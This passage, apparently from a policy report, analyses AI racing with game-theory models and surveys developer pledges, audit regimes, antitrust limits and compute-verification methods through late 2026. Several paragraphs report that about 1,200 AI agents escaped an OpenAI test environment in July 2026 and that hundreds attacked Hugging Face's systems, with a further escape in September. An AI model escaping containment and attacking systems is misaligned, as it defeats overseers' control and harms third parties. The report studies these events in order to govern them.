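If losing control is as bad as a safe victory is good (C = 1), the states face a prisoner's dilemma in the first row and a stag hunt in the other two. Unequal states may face neither game. For example, one state might have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both took the same precautions. With C = 2 and the other values from the first row, this leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races because cutting corners gives it the best chance of winning.

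Those who see competition between AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma argue that falling behind is a more immediate danger than losing control of AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this in a formula in which a state's security equals its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. Precautions slow a state down, so under this formula it does better without them whatever its rival does. But the formula leaves out the danger of disaster, so on its own it produces a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1. If ψ is lower, both states prefer racing together to pausing together.

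Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the AI race. They argue that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, that its benefits may be smaller than its supporters think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

Roussel and colleagues think that states increasingly fear losing control. They cite opinion polls, open letters and new government safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how governments weigh the danger against the benefits of winning.

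Developers' own statements also do not settle whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same things as one in a stag hunt.

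### When a lead is permanent

In ordinary repeated play, the victim of a defection can always retaliate, but a developer with a decisive lead might not have to fear retaliation. With the usual payoffs and a δ of 0.9, lasting restraint is worth 20 to each of two rivals and lasting rivalry is worth 10, as calculated earlier. A permanent lead gives the leader 3 in every period, which is worth 30, and gives the other side nothing.

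Now suppose that a rival who breaks the agreement secures a permanent lead with probability *q*. If it fails, it earns 3 once and 1 in every later period, which is worth 12. Breaking the agreement pays when

30*q* + 12(1 − *q*) > 20,

or when *q* is above about 0.44. Greater patience barely helps. The threshold for *q* is 1 − 1/(2δ), which stays below one half however patient the rivals are, because a rival who cares more about the future also values a permanent lead more. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accordingly judges the stability of possible AI treaties by how much each would increase the first defector's chance of winning the race.

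Fear of disaster can offset the temptation to break the agreement. If breaking it had more than a one in three chance of leaving both sides with nothing, even a rival otherwise certain to win would keep the agreement, because it would expect less than 20 from breaking it.

A leader might instead promise to treat its rival well after winning. Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) argued that shifting power undermines such promises, because the side that grows stronger will later have no reason to keep them. In the example, the leader could earn 3 instead of 2 by breaking its promise, and its rival could not punish it.

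Paying the rival in advance does not help if the shift is large and fast enough. Two restrained rivals together earn 4 per period. Even if the leader handed over all 4 today, its rival would prefer lasting rivalry, which is worth 10.

Smaller, continuing concessions may work when power shifts more slowly. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They found that this pact can sometimes be self-enforcing. But the leader must have something to lose if it stops sharing, and a permanent lead could remove its incentive to share.

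### How careful will developers be?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who choose how many precautions to take. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its AI has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

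A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All choose the same safety level *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs it 1/*n* times the same amount. These effects balance when

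*se*/µ = 1/*n*, or *s* = µ/(*en*).

If this is above 1, the teams take full precautions. More teams and more enmity make the teams less careful. A higher µ makes them more careful, because winning then depends more on skill and less on skipping precautions.

A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If everyone's capability is public, the winner chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second-best team. When *e* is 1, the winner's safety level is no higher than its lead, because if it took more precautions, a rival that took none could overtake it.

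The formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, more information either increases the risk or leaves it unchanged. A team that does not know its own capability cannot tell whether it needs to cut corners. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner is careless only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, even a strong winner is careless if another team is evenly matched with it.

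More information about capabilities can sometimes reduce the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of only 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if it knows both teams' capabilities. More teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and capabilities are private, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. At a µ of 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent if capabilities are private, but raises it from 8 to 19 per cent if they are public.

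### Adding luck to the race

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the competitor with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed luck to affect the outcome. In their model, the decisiveness of the race, *m*, measures how reliably the better performer wins. A competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins 65 per cent of the time when *m* is 6 and 88 per cent when *m* is 20.

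Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small advantage gained by cutting corners is more likely to bring victory. Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities helps. In the main example, with two hostile states, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6. Below that, evenly matched states gain little from cutting corners, and states that know they are far behind have less reason to gamble.

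Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so both take fewer precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the role of information with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated the size of its missile force, and the United States built rapidly because it believed it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles, compared with its own 40. They contrast this with the space race, in which the launch of Sputnik publicly showed that the two countries were close. But the rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of the first Soviet intercontinental missile, so the two cases are not independent.

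### When rules help and when they get in the way

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when regulators should require precautions. In the model, an unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one, but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whoever earns the most.

In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. Two unsafe developers then do better than two safe ones if *s*(1 − *p*) is above 1. But an unsafe developer can also beat a safe one and take the whole prize, so developers learn to be unsafe unless *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). The table shows the outcomes when unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work.

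| Chance of a setback | Better for both developers | What developers learn to do | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | unsafe | unsafe | harmful |
| 33% to 78% | safe | unsafe | helpful |
| Above 78% | safe | safe | little or none |

In the middle row, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma up to 67 per cent. Above that, they form a stag hunt, but neither developer is confident enough to act safely.

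Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' own payoffs. If a setback also hurt people outside the race, requiring safety would be worthwhile at lower levels of risk. They found that in long races, where income along the way matters more than the prize, safe behaviour spreads more easily and regulators may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking.

Regulators may not know how risky a technology is until it is in wide use. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes letting developers choose whether to sign a mutual safety pledge, with penalties only for signatories who break it. In one version, the penalty cuts a violator's development speed from 1.5 to 0.5, compared with 1 for a safe developer.

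Developers that sign a safety pledge and mean to keep it still work unsafely when a rival refuses to sign. The rival therefore faces no penalty but cannot take advantage of a careful developer, much as a delegated mediator protects a player who signs up alone. When the risk is low, developers decline the pledge and race openly. When the risk is moderate, they work safely more often than under penalties alone, and the pledge does not hinder low-risk innovation. But if punishing a cheat slows the punisher too much, some developers sign and then cheat.

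This result depends on every violation being detected. It also comes from a simulated population of 100 developers who learn by imitation, which is a poor model of a single race between a few companies.

### Stopping a race that has already started

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh modelled two firms that advance a technology until they choose to stop for good. The risk of a disaster, which would end both firms' profits, depends on the more advanced firm's technology. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the time the risk equals the rate at which a firm could increase its profits by continuing alone. Either firm can stop first at that point, knowing that the other will then want to stop too.

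But the firms might stop very late from everyone else's point of view, because they consider only their own losses. If continuing would increase a firm's profits by 10 per cent a year, the firms might not stop until the risk of disaster also reached 10 per cent a year.

If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until a disaster happens. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. If each firm thinks the other is too likely to be a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

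*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can slow down, pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Suppose profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both firms race, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If both firms keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year without risk. Both prefer this to racing if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 10 per cent a year.

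AI developers may still fail to restrain themselves jointly. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is high. Restraint is also harder if firms can hide new capabilities until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

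This conclusion is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. The teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so learning about a rival's capability can only change how hard they race. Firms that can respond to each other, however, need to see what their rivals are doing.

### How long could a pause last?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed by two states. The follower is six months behind the leader but gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stopped, the follower would therefore need 12 months to catch up, and the leader would have up to 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the follower.

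Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a state cheats, the faster it can advance. After 24 months of the pause, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. With less time to respond, inspectors must find violations sooner, which costs more. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the response time falls below 6.9 months.

| Conditions | How long states can sustain the pause |
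|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both states also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it cannot begin |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, nearly twice as long as the longest pause in the table. Growth in computing power shortens the response time, so a treaty that also limited new chips should last longer.

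A smaller gap between the states makes agreement harder. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan's costs exclude the risk that inspections will expose military weaknesses, which Coe and Vaynman considered the main obstacle to arms control. Gan presents the figures as illustrations, not estimates.

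### Which conclusions depend on guesses

Some conclusions hold across very different models. Rivals are less careful, or less willing to pause, when losing the race would be worse for them. Slow detection makes restraint harder for the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model and the states in Gan's, as it does in ordinary repeated play. When restraint is an equilibrium, racing often is too, so rivals may still need to convince each other that they will hold back.

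Other conclusions depend on the models' assumptions. Openness about capabilities is dangerous in a decisive race between hostile rivals but can help in a less decisive one. Emery-Xu and colleagues find in their model that evenly matched rivals take the most risks when capabilities are public, but they also describe an earlier paper by Stafford and others, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which a larger gap between rivals increases the risk when enmity is high. In that paper, a laggard that is not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

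The most important numbers in these models are guesses. Roussel and colleagues based their 15 per cent risk on surveys of researchers, while Gan took a figure of 75 per cent for an unrestrained race from an AI Futures Project scenario. In Han and colleagues' short race, requiring safety would be harmful if the chance of a setback were 15 per cent, but helpful if it were 75 per cent. Nor has anyone measured the chance that a secret advance would give a state a permanent lead. In the earlier example, a state that put this chance at 40 per cent would keep the agreement, but one that put it at 50 per cent would break it.

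## Commitments, auditors and verification among AI developers

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions its models need. The news site Semafor reported that under the new version 3.0, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

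This condition fits the race models in which a developer can be only as cautious as its lead allows. But it makes the promise harder to check, because rivals would need to know how far ahead Anthropic was as well as what it was doing. Anthropic itself also decides whether the condition is met.

California's SB 53 gives some promises legal force. Since January 2026 the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it, or risk fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore discourages secret violations but lets a developer withdraw a promise openly. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to satisfy the law, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

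Developers could make their promises depend on test results instead of on who is ahead. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. Because everyone pauses, a developer that reports a failure does not fall behind. But a developer that was already behind might raise a false alarm to stop the leader. In one version, a single auditor tests everyone's models, which would make false alarms harder and give the developers the same evidence.

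### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI laboratories signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

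In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued on 12 September that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and in July about 1,200 AI agents escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them. Hundreds of those agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

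Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, similar to an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the example of a model that can exploit software flaws by itself at a certain rate. Its developer would have to show that the model met alignment standards before further development or release. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, and this agreement would require inspections.

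The order of the steps matters because developers can more safely agree to a limit once someone can check it. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other developers. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Elon Musk also supported Amodei but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has released a model, but a pause that covers only releases lets each company build a hidden lead, which makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Such a pause also would not have prevented the July attack, in which about 95 per cent of the agents were running an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight.

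*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turns to legislation, which would also bind developers that don't volunteer. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles that Amodei wants in law, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from completely taking over its own development, and pacing in general.

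### Why others reject a slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, noting that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. OpenAI's conduct gives this argument some support, since the company paused part of its training after the July attack, and again in September after another escape, without any agreement with its rivals. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, also argued that AI companies can deliver safe products without coordinating, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

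But a developer that counts only its own losses, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, may stop too late to protect everyone else. OpenAI's pauses also followed incidents, so they don't show that a company would stop before a first disaster while a rival continued.

President Donald Trump rejects a slowdown because he thinks the United States must stay ahead of China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If he is right about how much the winner would gain, and a disaster is unlikely or would not do much harm, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma.

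Amodei accepts that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and strengthening protection against model theft. But Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The measures that would make a slowdown safe for one side therefore look hostile to the other, as in Jervis's security dilemma.

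Other critics suspect the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, compared regulation combined with an antitrust exemption to digging a moat. The leaders could gain from rules that preserve the current ranking, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei wrote his essay. Whether a rule protects the leaders depends on what it restricts. Expensive audits are hardest on small companies, but a limit on using AI to improve AI mostly constrains the companies with the best models.

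### Who chooses the auditor

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Under the accord, an outside auditor assesses both the monitoring and the internal checks, and an independent committee of the company's board reviews the audit reports.

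On 3 December the administration met the companies to set deadlines. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said each company would also "aim to" have its board committee meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". The FTC is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that lied about its audits might therefore face a penalty under ordinary consumer law, but one that openly abandoned the Accord probably would not. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the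 administration was considering giving the commitments legal force.

An auditor that depends on its client for work has a reason to overlook problems. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each one mattered. The Accord is closer to Gujarat's original system than to the one tested in the experiment, because companies hire their own auditors.

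The European Union's AI Act relies on a public authority instead. It applies extra rules to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations does so. Developers of these models must evaluate them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules.

California's legislators have considered a market for private AI auditing. The table describes the 2025 versions of two bills. SB 813 would let the state's Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and would restrict their conflicts of interest.

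| | Who chooses the checker | What the checker may see | Whom it tells | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | the company, which also pays | internal controls and detection systems | the company's board committee | the committee enforces repairs |
| EU AI Act | the Commission, which can use its own staff or outside experts | documents, the model and, if needed, its source code | the Commission | fines, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model |
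| SB 813 | the developer, from a list of approved bodies | whatever the body's approved plan requires | the body reports yearly to the state | the developer loses its certificate and legal protection |
| AB 1405 | the audited company | what the company provides | the company | the public can report a dishonest auditor to the state |

Under SB 813, the approved bodies would compete for developers' business, so a body could attract clients by being lenient. The Attorney General's power to withdraw approval would limit this only if somebody noticed the leniency.

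The largest fine under the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission caught one violation in ten, a 3 per cent fine would deter only violations worth less than 0.3 per cent of turnover. An order to withdraw a model from the European market could cost a developer much more.

Embedded evaluators could see more than any of these auditors, because they would watch a model's training as well as its results. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large American banks. Those supervisors have legal powers, but an evaluator invited in by a company can be sent away by it. Like a mediator who can only walk out, an evaluator would rely mainly on the threat to leave and say why.

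METR, one of the evaluation groups Amodei has in mind, has in the past refused payment from the companies whose models it evaluates, although it has accepted free access to those models. Refusing payment removes one reason for leniency, but an evaluator may still fear losing access. A group that worked inside several companies could compare their practices, which no single company can do, but it would have to avoid carrying commercial secrets between them.

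### Warning rivals about accidents

Developers share some information about dangers directly with each other. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That summer Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models and published the results, which gave each company some evidence about its rival's models beyond the rival's own test results.

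A company that reports an accident helps its rivals avoid the same mistake but may damage its own reputation. It has more reason to be honest if somebody else is likely to reveal what happened. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. If an accident stays inside a company, no outside party can disclose it. SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, usually within 15 days, but the state relies largely on what the developers tell it.

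Governments face the same difficulty. In September the United States and China announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would also cover how to test advanced models and keep human judgement in control, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports.

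The channel resembles a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Such a warning can stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. This is useful even between rivals that are racing, because neither gains from an accidental war. But a channel only works if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

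A warning channel does not limit how fast the US or China develops AI. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination against safety risks, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

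### What competitors may legally discuss

An agreement between companies to develop AI more slowly resembles a cartel's agreement to produce less. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement that does nothing but restrict output as illegal without weighing its benefits. They judge other kinds of cooperation under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

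Holland & Knight think that if a court places a slowdown in the first group, any safety argument for it would probably fail. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low prices would lead to dangerous work. Companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable. A federal law on joint research protects such projects, but only partially, according to Holland & Knight.

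Six days after Amodei published his September essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting Amodei's proposals on the day he published them, and that the July letter shows the coordination had begun earlier. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

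The case depends on whether the companies only agreed with a rival's opinion or agreed to act on it. In a stag hunt, a public statement by each company that it would slow down if the others did might help them cooperate, but it may also become evidence against them in court.

European law raises similar questions. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, cites the European Commission's 2021 decision to fine BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers held back a technology that would have reduced harm, whereas supporters of pacing want to hold back one that might cause it. But the case shows that companies can break competition law by limiting technical progress, even if they don't fix prices.

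AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson, the FTC chair, had already said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new rules. Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, was more open. He offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern and pointed to official guidance from 2014 on sharing information about cyberattacks.

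That guidance lets competitors exchange technical details of threats and defences, but it does not cover prices, output or business plans. By analogy, AI companies could probably tell each other how a model escaped a test, but discussing when they will train or release the next one would be much riskier. Rivals that want to pause together need the information about timing more. New guidance would not protect them from private lawsuits either, because only Congress can create an exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether a joint slowdown needs special protection.

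Hiring an intermediary would not solve the legal problem, as AC-Treuhand's fines show. Amodei suggested that the government could mediate between the companies or at least permit them to coordinate. A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid the problem, since developers would not need to agree with their rivals on one.

### Checking a limit without revealing secrets

Suppose two governments agree that nobody in either country may use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, the level in the EU's rules. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, so 10,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach the limit. Because training at this scale needs so many chips for so long, a limit on computing is easier to check than a limit on ideas.

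Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. Since a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, they could record each chip's serial number and buyer, and inspectors could later count the chips in each data centre. Inspectors can also help verify a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal from a trusted computer. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from that computer, because no signal travels faster than light. In late 2025 Nvidia built optional software that uses this kind of timing.

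Inspectors would then need to know what the chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model held in its memory, which is a short number calculated from the model's contents. The fingerprint does not reveal the contents, but any change to them would almost certainly change the fingerprint. Inspectors would choose chips at random, and the developer would have to show that each fingerprint from those chips came from a training run it had declared.

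With this method, inspectors need to check only a sample of the chips. If a developer with 100,000 chips secretly used 1 per cent of them for another run, inspectors who checked 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip used in that run. The secret run would also need about 290 days to reach the limit, which would give inspectors time to return.

Checking a declared run requires repeating part of it with the developer's model and data. Inspectors could do this on a sealed computer that both sides had examined beforehand and that reports only whether the results match, so they would learn whether the developer had told the truth without taking its model away. This design is meant to ease the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between catching cheats and exposing secrets.

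Secure hardware could make such checks automatic. Some chips contain a secret key that they use to sign a statement about the software they are running. Nvidia already sells AI chips with this feature to customers who want to protect their data from the owner of a data centre. But in October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD processors. With these keys, the researchers could also forge evidence that Nvidia's protections were switched on. A government that wanted to cheat would own its chips and could spend far more on attacking them. Secure hardware would therefore need tamper-evident seals, cameras or visits by inspectors as well.

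Cryptographic proofs would let a developer show what it computed without asking anyone to trust its chips. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. In 2024, one group of researchers proved in less than 15 minutes that a language model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had produced a particular output. Training is much harder to prove. Another group needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image-recognition model with only 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years, and the largest language models have tens of thousands of times as many parameters.

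Even a perfect proof covers only the calculation the developer declared, so it cannot rule out other work on hidden chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. If the chips were as fast as an H100, 10,000 of them could reach the limit in about a month.

A developer could also cheat by dividing the work among small sites. A data centre with 100,000 chips uses roughly 140 megawatts and is hard to hide from satellites, but 1,000 chips use only about 1.4 megawatts and might fit in an ordinary warehouse. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers spread across three continents. Slow connections between sites make distributed training less efficient, especially for larger models.

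Other evasions would not require hidden chips. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt tasks many times, which can look much like serving customers. Better methods also help, and the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that they halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a fixed limit would allow models that had previously needed eight times as much computing. Chip records would help even less in enforcing Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that improves AI, because inspectors would need to know what the computing was for.

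In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six ways for governments to verify agreements on AI, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. The methods fail in different ways, so a cheat would have to defeat several at once. For example, an engineer who knows about a secret data centre can report it even if every recorded chip is being used as agreed. But Baker and colleagues warned that many of the technologies had not yet been built or tested against a determined attacker.

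The last row of the table below describes what such a treaty could achieve if these methods worked. The other rows describe arrangements that existed in December 2026.

| Arrangement | Detection | Credible punishment | Confidentiality | Independent third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | weak, since outsiders cannot easily judge its lead | mainly damage to its reputation | strong | none that can order a pause |
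| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | potentially strong inside both companies | publicity if an evaluator leaves | depends on the evaluators' discretion | yes, but the company can end its access |
| White House Accord | covers safety controls, not the pace of development | no formal penalty | strong, since reports go to the board | partly, since the company hires the auditor |
| EU AI Act | strong powers to demand documents and test models | fines and orders to withdraw a model | officials have a legal duty to protect secrets | yes, a public authority |
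| Frontier Model Forum | depends on what members report | weak | limited to members | no |
| US–China incident channel | depends on what each government admits | none | strong | no |
| Treaty limiting computing | good for large declared sites, poor for hidden chips | would depend on the governments | strong in principle, unproven at scale | would need inspectors whom both sides trust |
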